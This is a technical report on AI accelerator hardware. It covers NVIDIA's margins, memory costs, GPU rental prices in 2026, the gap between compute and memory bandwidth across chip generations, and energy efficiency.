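Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, which implies a gross margin of about 80%. NVIDIA probably earns a lower margin on most Blackwell chips, because it sells them in servers and racks with lower-margin parts. Its company-wide margin has been about 73%. Purchases in Epoch AI's sales data total about $196 billion for 2025, while components for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips cost about $52 billion. The two totals do not cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest a similar margin, with components making up only about a quarter of what buyers paid.

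Without sparsity, the B200 performs about 40,000 trillion bit-operations per second. At its production cost of $6,400, that is 6.3 trillion per dollar, compared with the 3.6 trillion that Google gets from the TPU v6e. This comparison favors NVIDIA, because Google's price includes its partner's profit. But it suggests that the TPU looks so good in the sales data mainly because Google doesn't pay NVIDIA's margin, not because TPUs are unusually cheap to make.

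An 80% margin means the price is five times the production cost, so competition could in principle make chips much cheaper without any technical progress. If rivals forced NVIDIA's margin down to 50%, a B200 that sells for $32,000 would sell for $12,800. Performance per dollar would rise 2.5 times, equal to 2.3 years of growth at 49% a year. Selling at production cost would raise it fivefold, equal to four years of growth. NVIDIA could not sell at cost for long, because the margin has to pay for chip design and software.

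Such a gain could happen only once, and a trend fitted while margins were falling would overstate technical progress. The gain would also require enough chips to meet demand. If NVIDIA cut prices during a shortage, most of the profit it gave up would go to the cloud companies that got the chips, because they could still charge their customers the market price.

### Memory's share of the cost

Memory has become a larger share of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, across chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Total component spending grew by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that.

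The rise in memory's share is probably real, although the estimates are rough. If only the HBM prices are wrong, the share was between 48% and 56% at the start and between 60% and 67% at the end. If every component's cost is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. But an error in the price of HBM or packaging would probably affect both dates in the same way and leave most of the rise intact. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the shares cover only the chips, not the host processors, networking or buildings.

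Part of the reason is that each chip now has more memory. The B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100. Memory also costs more. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) found that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, or about 16% a year, both per gigabyte of capacity and per gigabyte per second of bandwidth. If a chip has 2.4 times the memory at 1.35 times the price per gigabyte, its memory costs 3.2 times as much.

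Meanwhile, DDR4, a standard type of memory used in servers and PCs, got cheaper. Between 2022 and 2025, its cost of capacity fell 46% and its cost of bandwidth fell 55%. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, attribute the difference between DDR4 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to manufacturing. They say HBM makers stack more memory dies in each unit and pack more data into each die, which makes the stacks harder to produce and package.

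In 2026 ordinary memory became scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that first-quarter contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two newer types of ordinary memory, were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier, respectively. In April, SemiAnalysis expected LPDDR5 to pass $10 per gigabyte on the open market within the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). That is two-thirds of the $15 Epoch AI assumes for the B200's much faster HBM. Ma and Patterson still expect HBM to become more expensive and ordinary memory cheaper in the long run.

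The surge matters for AI because servers contain a lot of ordinary memory alongside the accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would take about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. It expected B200 prices to rise by up to 20% by the end of the year. At the prices above, a 20% rise is at least $6,000 per chip, twice the cost of the chip's HBM. Higher component costs may not explain the whole increase, since SemiAnalysis also found that server makers were raising prices by much more than their costs had risen. A 20% price rise would cancel about five and a half months of growth at 49% a year.

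NVIDIA buys so much memory that suppliers charge it well below the market rate, according to SemiAnalysis. AMD gets no such discount and generally puts more memory on each chip, so expensive memory makes it harder for AMD to force down NVIDIA's margin through competition.

### Hourly rents

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. The rent covers the server, electricity and building as well as the chip. Unlike a purchase price, it shows what an hour of computing is worth at that moment.

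SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud providers and customers about one-year contracts for the H100. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, publishes an index of shorter-term rents. The table combines the history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* with figures from Ornn's index, in dollars per GPU per hour:

| Date | H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | H100, short-term (Ornn) | B200, short-term (Ornn) |
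|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Late 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | – | – |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | – | 2.31 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – | 4.95 |
| September 2026 | – | 3.28 | 6.75 |
| December 2026 | – | – | 8.92 |

The B200 figures for March and April come from the investor Tunguz. Both September figures come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the December figure comes from Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*.

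Rents fell while chips improved until late 2025, then rose. The midpoint of the range for a one-year H100 contract fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21% a year. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which also includes short-term rents, fell faster, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.84. The contract rent then rose almost 40% by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling because Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply.

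SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Expensive memory also raised server prices, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new data centres, so fewer chips came up for rent. By March, H100s and B200s were nearly impossible to rent on a contract of any length, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

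A higher rent for an old chip is a sign of shortage. An H100 is no faster than it was in 2022, and the GB300 delivers the same performance for 43% of the purchase price. If anyone could buy a GB300 at that price and use it immediately, few customers would pay more than before to rent an H100. They pay more because they can't get enough new chips and because the computing is worth more to them than it costs to produce.

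The supply of computing power also depends on how long old chips stay in use. Many investors had expected GPUs to lose their value quickly, and the short seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating how long the chips would last. High rents are evidence against Burry's view, at least for now, because an owner has no reason to retire a chip that still earns more than its running costs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that open-weight models give older GPUs useful work that costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (pieces of text) when the rented hardware is fully used. Ornn's business is trading computing power, so it has an interest in old chips keeping their value.

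Blackwell rents rose far more than H100 rents. On Ornn's index, the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $8.92 in early December, so a dollar of rent bought about a quarter as much computing as it had nine months before. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, it would take more than three years to make up for that. An owner who charged $8.92 around the clock would take in $78,000 in a year, about twice the chip's purchase price. Purchase prices therefore greatly understate what developers who had to rent at short notice paid for computing in 2026.

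The figures for a single chip vary widely, however. In the three months to December, the B200's rent rose 40% on Ornn's index and 20% on SemiAnalysis's, where it went from $5.52 to $6.62. The March figure may have been unusually low, since SemiAnalysis reported at about that time that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that companies were paying $2.74 an hour for H100s in mid-October, when the typical advertised rate was $3.53.

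Customers also seem to be paying for memory. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, the H200 at $6.88, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. The H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it rented for 2.3 times as much. The B200 rented for 3.2 times as much as the H100 but performs only about 2.5 times as many bit-operations. The H200's rent had risen almost 15% in a week, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but peak FLOP/s alone cannot explain differences this large.

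By the end of November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. New US rules had also stopped cloud companies from renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, which freed capacity for others. But Сизов quotes staff at two index providers who saw little change. Ornn's head of markets saw only a small, one-off dip in short-term rents, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. SpaceX's reduced rent was still above the market indexes, so the cut may reflect its high earlier prices more than a glut.

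*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of tokens fell sharply in 2026 while GPU rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that rents chips at short notice and sells tokens therefore pays more for its chips and earns less per token.

The largest AI developers avoid much of this by signing four- or five-year contracts, often for 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s at a time. Those that signed before the shortage can keep paying the old rate until their contracts end, while smaller companies and latecomers pay the new one.

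## What chip specifications show about memory

The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has doubled about every 3.4 years since 2007, while their FP16 speed has doubled every 1.4 years. In FP16, most of the recent widening of the gap between them came in two steps, with the V100 in 2017 and the H100 in 2022, and Rubin has narrowed it again. Since 2022 the gap has grown mainly in formats with fewer bits.

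### The memory wall before AI

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the worry back to the computer scientist John Ousterhout, who warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. *Hitting the Memory Wall* (Wulf and McKee, 1995) named the problem and analysed it with a simple calculation.

An ordinary processor keeps some data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. When the data it needs is not there, it has to go to main memory, which consists of slower chips called DRAM. If a share p of accesses finds its data in the cache, the average access takes

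t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m,

where t_c is the access time of the cache and t_m that of main memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache speeds up along with the processor, so t_c stays at one clock cycle. But they put the growth in processor speed at 80% a year and in DRAM speed at only 7%, so t_m, measured in clock cycles, grew by a factor of 1.80/1.07 = 1.68 every year. Even a perfect cache cannot hold data that the program has never used before. On their assumptions p therefore stays below 100%, and the second term eventually dominates.

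In most programs, at least one instruction in five uses memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, these programs hit the memory wall, where memory alone determines their running time and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee assumed that main memory started out four times slower than the cache and that 1% of accesses missed the cache. On those assumptions, the average access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010, so programs would hit the wall in less than a decade.

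They also wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong", because earlier forecasts of an end to progress had all rested on unstated assumptions that proved false. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* calls the assumption of a fixed miss rate the main error and disputes that first-time misses are inevitable. Growth in processor speed also fell far below 80% a year in the 2000s.

Only part of Wulf and McKee's argument applies to AI chips. They were concerned with how long each memory access takes. Matrix multiplication is so predictable that a chip can request data before it needs it, so bytes per second matter more than the delay on each access. But their point that the gap between processor and memory speed grows exponentially still holds.

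### Twenty years of server hardware

The best-known version of the argument for AI comes from Gholami and colleagues, who compared growth over 20 years:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s of server hardware | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

At these rates, the number of FLOP hardware can perform per byte it reads grows by 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. It grew about 600-fold over the whole period.

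The arithmetic series runs from the R10000, a 1990s general-purpose processor of the kind used to train the early image-recognition network LeNet-5, to modern AI accelerators. It therefore includes two one-time changes, the switch to GPUs and the arrival of tensor cores. The rate for links also looks low for recent AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the bandwidth of the standard connection to the host computer grew only 12% a year, from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. But the bandwidth of NVIDIA's own link, NVLink, grew 35% a year, from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 3,000 on Rubin.

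Gholami and colleagues also found that every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew 410-fold, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. They did not expect models to keep growing that fast, but by 2022 the largest ones already could not fit in the memory of a single chip.

Gholami and colleagues attribute the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth partly to design choices. Accelerator designers have prioritized peak FLOP/s, often leaving out caches to make room for more arithmetic units. General-purpose processors kept their caches, and Gholami and colleagues say this makes them much better than GPUs at bandwidth-limited problems, although their peak speed is about a tenth as high. They suggest a chip between the two, with less arithmetic capacity than a GPU but better caches and more memory.

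### Memory in the specification studies

The two studies that fitted trends to the speeds of AI chips did the same for memory. The table shows doubling times in years, with Epoch AI's 90% intervals in brackets:

| | Epoch AI, 47 AI chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues, all 102 GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 2.3 (FP32) | 1.43 (FP16) | 1.32 (FP16) |
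| Memory capacity | 4 (3–6) | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 (3–5) | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Yearly growth in speed per unit of bandwidth | 14% | 32.5% | 30.2% |

The studies' results for memory roughly agree, since the doubling times for all 102 GPUs fall within Epoch AI's intervals. Their estimates of how fast the gap widened differ because Epoch AI's FP32 series leaves out tensor cores. The 14% in the table follows from its two doubling times.

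The gap also depends on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP32 speed per unit of bandwidth grew by 23.5% a year. For FP64, the ratio grew by 10.6% a year on GPUs with many FP64 units and did not grow on the others. Ma and Patterson report that NVIDIA's FP64 speed rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, so the ratio grew by about 17% a year. Their period ends with the H100, when FP64 speed was at its peak, so a later end date would show a smaller gap.

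Bandwidth has also grown unevenly. Until 2016 NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs used GDDR, a cheaper type of memory still common in gaming cards. The P100, the first to use HBM, had more than twice the bandwidth of the previous generation's best GPU but only half the memory capacity. HBM bandwidth has since grown by 26.8% a year, about 14 percentage points faster than GDDR bandwidth. FP32 speed per unit of bandwidth stopped rising for a few years after the switch to HBM, until NVIDIA's tensor cores began to support TF32 in 2020.

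### Why bandwidth lags

A memory stack's bandwidth is the number of data pins that connect it to the processor, multiplied by the bits each pin carries per second and divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The first HBM had 1,024 pins at 1 gigabit per second, or 128 gigabytes per second. Ma and Patterson list the maximum for each generation since:

| Generation | Year | Pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Gigabytes per second per stack | Dies per stack | Gibibytes per stack | NVIDIA chip (stacks) |
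|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | Rubin (8) |

The B100 is a close relative of the B200. A gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte.

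Bandwidth per HBM stack grew 16-fold in 13 years, or 24% a year. For the first five generations, all the growth came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the number of pins instead, and its standard speed per pin is lower than HBM3E's maximum.

Adding stacks is difficult because they sit beside the processor and connect through its edge, which Ma and Patterson call the shoreline. Doubling a processor's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge. Dies have now nearly reached the reticle limit, so the edge has stopped growing, while smaller transistors still make room for more arithmetic. NVIDIA gained more edge by joining two dies in one package. This let it go from five stacks on the H100 to eight on the B200, although each B200 die has only four.

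Taller stacks don't solve the problem. All the dies in a stack share the same pins, so adding dies increases capacity but not bandwidth.

The capacity of DRAM dies is also growing more slowly than before. It used to quadruple every three to six years. The 8-gigabit die appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect the next fourfold increase to take more than ten years. That would be growth of less than 15% a year, compared with at least 26% before.

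### FLOP per byte, chip by chip

A chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of FLOP it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use this ratio to separate programs limited by memory from those limited by arithmetic. If a program's arithmetic intensity (the FLOP it performs per byte it reads or writes) is below the ratio, the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

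The table uses dense speeds in trillions of FLOP/s. The fastest format is the fastest floating-point one (the A100 ran some integer formats faster).

| Chip | FP16 speed | Speed in fastest format | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte, FP16 | FLOP per byte, fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 16 or 32 | 0.90 | 139 | 139 |
| A100 | 312 | 312 (FP16) | 80 | 2.04 | 153 | 153 |
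| H100 | 990 | 1,980 (FP8) | 80 | 3.35 | 296 | 591 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 186–192 | 8.0 | 313 | 1,250 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 15,000 (FP4) | 288 | 8.0 | 313 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 288 | 19.2 | 208 | 1,823 |

The B200 and B300 rows describe the versions in GB200 and GB300 racks, with FP4 speeds from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. The Rubin figures are NVIDIA's for its 72-GPU rack. The same chips are slower in eight-GPU servers, which is why SemiAnalysis lists a lower FP4 speed for the B300.

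The FP16 gap widened with every generation through Blackwell, but by very different amounts. The P100 had about 26 FLOP per byte. Tensor cores raised the figure more than fivefold in one generation, to 139 on the V100. The H100 nearly doubled the A100's figure, while the B200 added only 6%. Rubin has 1.6 times the B300's FP16 speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so its FLOP per byte is a third lower. Over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, the FP16 gap grew by less than 5% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 32.5% a year since 2007, but their trend includes the jump to tensor cores, so it is a poor guide to those nine years.

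NVIDIA has also narrowed the gap within generations by pairing the same processor with faster memory. The first A100, with 40 gigabytes of memory and 1.56 terabytes per second of bandwidth, had a ratio of 201 FLOP per byte, compared with 153 for the 80-gigabyte version in the table. The H200 is an H100 with bandwidth raised to 4.8 terabytes per second, which lowers the ratio from 296 to 206.

Comparing chips in their fastest formats makes the gap look much worse, with FLOP per byte growing 13-fold from the V100 to Rubin, or 33% a year. This ratio exaggerates the problem when the format changes, because the same bandwidth delivers four times as many FP4 numbers as FP16 numbers.

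Counting FLOP per number read corrects for this. With each chip using its fastest format, the V100 performs 278 FLOP in the time it takes to read one number, the H100 591, the B200 625, the B300 938 and Rubin 911. These figures ignore the scale factors that FP4 needs. By this measure, the gap grew 3.3-fold in nine years, or about 14% a year. The correction works only if a program stores its data in the format it calculates in. If it stores some data in 16 bits but multiplies in 4 bits, it needs more bandwidth than this measure implies.

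Even after the correction, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened since 2022, because NVIDIA has devoted more of each chip to lower-precision arithmetic. The B300 runs FP4 arithmetic 50% faster than the B200 but has the same memory bandwidth. Rubin runs FP8 arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the B300 but has only 2.4 times the bandwidth. Rubin is better balanced for models that need 16 bits, but for models that can use eight, the gap is wider than on any earlier NVIDIA chip.

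### Rubin's changing bandwidth

Rubin's place in this comparison depends on a bandwidth figure that NVIDIA has changed several times. NVIDIA announced 13 terabytes per second in 2025, according to Lockwood, whose website tracks the chip's specifications. It then asked memory makers to exceed the HBM4 standard of 8 gigabits per second per pin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims* linked the request to competition from AMD's next chip and warned that the higher speed could put supply at risk. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reported that the target rose to 20.5 terabytes per second, based on 10 gigabits per second per pin. By June 2026, NVIDIA's preliminary datasheet listed 22 terabytes per second.

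At the end of October, Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that NVIDIA had quietly edited the Vera Rubin specifications. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory bandwidth in the 72-GPU rack fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second per GPU and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, while arithmetic speed stayed the same. Total memory bandwidth in the eight-GPU server fell further, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, or about 16 per GPU.

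A bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second across eight stacks requires 9.4 gigabits per second from each pin, 17% above the HBM4 standard. The eight-GPU version runs its memory at almost exactly the standard speed.

The bandwidth cut removed most of the improvement that NVIDIA had planned for FP4. At 22 terabytes per second, Rubin would have performed 1,591 FLOP per byte, 15% fewer than the B300. At 19.2 terabytes per second, it performs only 3% fewer. In eight-GPU servers, the number of FLOP per byte would rise instead. NVIDIA's datasheet for the B300 server implies 1,742 FLOP per byte, and the Rubin server would reach about 2,150 if its arithmetic speed stays as listed in June.

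Memory capacity could fall in Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra. In August 2026, when memory was scarce, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described designs with as little as 192 gigabytes, two-thirds of what Rubin has.

### Bandwidth per dollar

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar of launch price grew by 7.8% a year across all GPUs and by 5.6% among the fastest of each year, while FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41%. HBM hardly improved bandwidth per dollar, because the GPUs that used it also cost more.

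Recent chips can be compared using Epoch AI's price estimates. The GB200 and GB300 prices here follow from its figures for performance per dollar, so they are approximate:

| Chip | Price | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Megabytes per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | $5,700 | 0.73 | 128 |
| H100, at its 2022 price | $34,000 | 3.35 | 99 |
| H100, at its 2025 price | $26,000 | 3.35 | 129 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 8.0 | 216 |
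| GB300 | $42,000 | 8.0 | 190 |

Bandwidth per dollar nearly doubled between the H100's launch in 2022 and the GB300 in 2025, growing by about 25% a year. That is three times the long-run rate, but the H100 was an unusually poor starting point, since at launch it offered less bandwidth per dollar than the P100 had six years earlier. Measured from the P100 to the GB300, bandwidth per dollar grew only 4.5% a year, slightly below the trend for the fastest GPUs.

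Progress since the H100 has not been steady either. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 but costs more, so bandwidth per dollar fell by 12%. FP4 speed per dollar rose by about a third, and the GB300 has 50% more memory.

The gap between gains in arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth is largest over the full nine years. After inflation, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys 37 times as much arithmetic performance as a dollar spent on a P100, but only twice the bandwidth. Much of the 37-fold gain depends on using four-bit numbers. A developer who can use them gets about eight times as many numbers per second from memory for each dollar.

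## Energy efficiency: rated figures, whole systems and physical limits

The number of FP16 operations per joule that NVIDIA's fastest datacenter GPUs can perform has grown by about 55% a year since 2007, based on their rated power. Since the H100, however, most of the efficiency gain has come from using fewer bits per number. Electricity is still cheap compared with the chips, but each chip can draw only a limited amount of power, and reading memory uses a large part of it.

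### Rated efficiency

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that FP32 speed per watt doubled every 3.0 years (90% interval 2.7 to 3.3) among 43 AI chips, or grew 26% a year. For the fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per watt grew 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a rate between the two.

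Tensor cores explain most of the difference. Switching to them adds about 16% a year to the FP16 efficiency trend, as it does to the speed trend, and without the switch the 55% falls to about 34%. FP32 efficiency is also a poor guide to AI work. The L40, which has extra graphics hardware, is the most efficient chip in the 2023 study at FP32, with 0.30 trillion FLOP per joule. The H100 performs about 0.09 trillion in FP32 but 1.4 trillion in FP16.

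The estimates also depend on which chips are included. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from the US electric power industry's research institute, notes that the 40% estimate rests on nine widely used chips and has an interval of 30% to 60%. The 26% estimate is statistically firmer but may describe the leading AI chips less well.

Each chip also uses more power than its predecessors. Rated power rose from 171 watts for NVIDIA's best datacenter GPU in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300. Rated power grew by 8.6% a year among the fastest GPUs but by only 4.6% across all 102 that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, partly because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts.

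The next table divides the speeds and bandwidths of recent chips by the power ratings in a chart from the bank MUFG (2026). For the B300, it uses NVIDIA's maximum of 1,400 watts rather than 1,100.

| Chip | Rated watts | Trillion FLOP per joule, FP16 | Trillion FLOP per joule, fastest format | Gigabytes read per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 0.42 | 0.42 (FP16) | 3.0 |
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.78 (FP16) | 5.1 |
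| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 (FP8) | 4.8 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 8.3 (FP4) | 6.7 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 1.79 | 10.7 (FP4) | 5.7 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 1.74 | 15.2 (FP4) | 8.3 |

In FP16, Rubin performs only 23% more operations per joule than the H100 did four years earlier, or 5% growth a year. The gain is 2.7-fold in FP8, or 28% a year, and 5.4-fold with each chip in its fastest format, or 52% a year. Efficiency has therefore improved at roughly the old pace for developers whose models work in four bits, but very little for those who need 16.

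The figure for Rubin's power comes from a chart by the bank MUFG, which is a weak source. But Rubin would have to draw about 1,100 watts, less than half of MUFG's figure, for FP16 efficiency to have doubled every 3.0 years since the H100.

### From the chip to the building

A chip's power rating leaves out the equipment around it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a common server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, according to EPRI. The extra power goes to host processors, networking and fans. In a large cluster, the total is around 1,500 watts per GPU, more than twice the chip's rating.

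For the newer GB200 racks, Epoch AI multiplies three ratios. The server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Switches and management computers raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another factor of 1.4 at peak. The product is 2.44, so a 1,200-watt GPU needs about 2.9 kilowatts of building capacity, and the GPUs get 41% of the power.

Some of this overhead has fallen. The server ratio was 1.82 for the H100, so the move to GB200 racks cut server power by about 16% for the same GPU power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Google reports an average PUE of 1.1. Because PUE cannot go below 1, EPRI calculates that Google could save at most 9% more power by lowering it. Removing all the overhead within servers would improve efficiency only as much as two to three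 years of ordinary progress in chips.

Chips also often draw less than their rated power. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the power drawn by several accelerators running an eight-billion-parameter language model. While processing the prompt (prefill), the chips drew 75% to 100% of their rated power. While generating the answer one token at a time (decode), the A100 and H100 drew only 50% to 60%, because their arithmetic units were mostly idle until data arrived from memory. AMD's MI300 drew about 80% during decode.

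Idle chips also waste power. NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs drew about 20% of their rated power when idle, while the CS-3, a processor Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer, drew 80%. The CS-3's rated power is only 54% of that of H100s with the same peak speed, but it keeps that advantage only if it is heavily used.

Data centres achieve far less than the rated efficiency of their accelerators. EPRI estimates that large training runs use 30% to 40% of peak FLOP/s and that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average. At 35% utilisation and 70% of 1,500 watts, an H100 performs 0.33 trillion FP16 FLOP per joule, less than a quarter of its rated 1.41 trillion. Trends in rated efficiency can still be a fair guide to growth if utilisation and overheads change slowly. EPRI sees no clear trend in utilisation.

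### The energy cost of moving data

Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. For the A100, *TokenJoule* (2026) lists 105 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte read from HBM and 0.70 picojoules per FP16 operation on the tensor cores. Reading one 16-bit number therefore takes 210 picojoules, 150 times the 1.4 picojoules needed to multiply it and add the result to a sum. The H100 figures in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) imply a ratio of 180.

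Estimates of HBM's energy use per bit vary widely. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, less than a third of the 11.68 figure for the H100. The higher figure probably includes moving the data through the GPU as well as reading the memory stack. Even at 3.44 picojoules per bit, fetching a 16-bit number would take about 50 times as much energy as one multiply-and-add on an H100.

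Much of the energy goes into charging wires. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. A longer wire has more capacitance, so sending a bit further takes more energy. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but wires have not improved in the same way. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that capacitance per centimetre of wire had stayed about the same since 2007.

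*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares the energy used for arithmetic and memory reads in chips from two periods. In 45-nanometre chips, a floating-point operation took up to 3.7 picojoules, while reading 64 bits from ordinary memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. In a 7-nanometre Google TPU, an FP32 operation takes 1.31 picojoules, but the same memory read still takes about 1,300 picojoules, or 250 to 450 picojoules with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

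Reusing data that is already on the chip saves energy as well as time. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, reading a byte from DRAM takes about 100 times as much energy as reading it from on-chip memory. *TokenJoule* reports a much smaller gap on the A100, where HBM takes eight times as much energy per byte as the small memory beside the arithmetic units and about three times as much as the larger cache they share.

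On the A100, HBM and arithmetic use equal energy when a program performs 150 FLOP per byte, and they take equal time at 153 FLOP per byte. Below 150 FLOP per byte, memory dominates both the running time and the energy. Faster memory would shorten the running time, but it would not lower the energy per answer much unless each byte also took less energy to read.

Memory access and arithmetic also share the chip's limited power. At the energy figures above, reading HBM at full speed would use 313 watts of an H100's 700-watt rating, or 45%, and running its tensor cores at full speed would use another 515. The total exceeds the rating, so the chip could not sustain both. At the same energy per byte, Rubin's memory would use about 1,800 of the chip's 2,300 watts, so NVIDIA must have cut the energy per byte to make Rubin's bandwidth usable.

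### How far present technology could go

Ho and colleagues estimate the highest efficiency that chips could reach with today's basic technology, called CMOS. They start from the energy of one 4-bit operation:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The first term is the energy for switching transistors and the second is for charging the wires between them. They give each input a range:

| Input | Range | Reasoning |
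|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Well above the minimum heat from erasing a bit, so that switching is reliable |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time; real chips add control circuits |
| C, capacitance per centimetre of wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads | From ten times better than today to no improvement |
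| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today; shrinks with transistors |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

The Landauer limit, the minimum heat from erasing a bit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Ho and colleagues leave out current that leaks through idle transistors because they calculate that it would add little.

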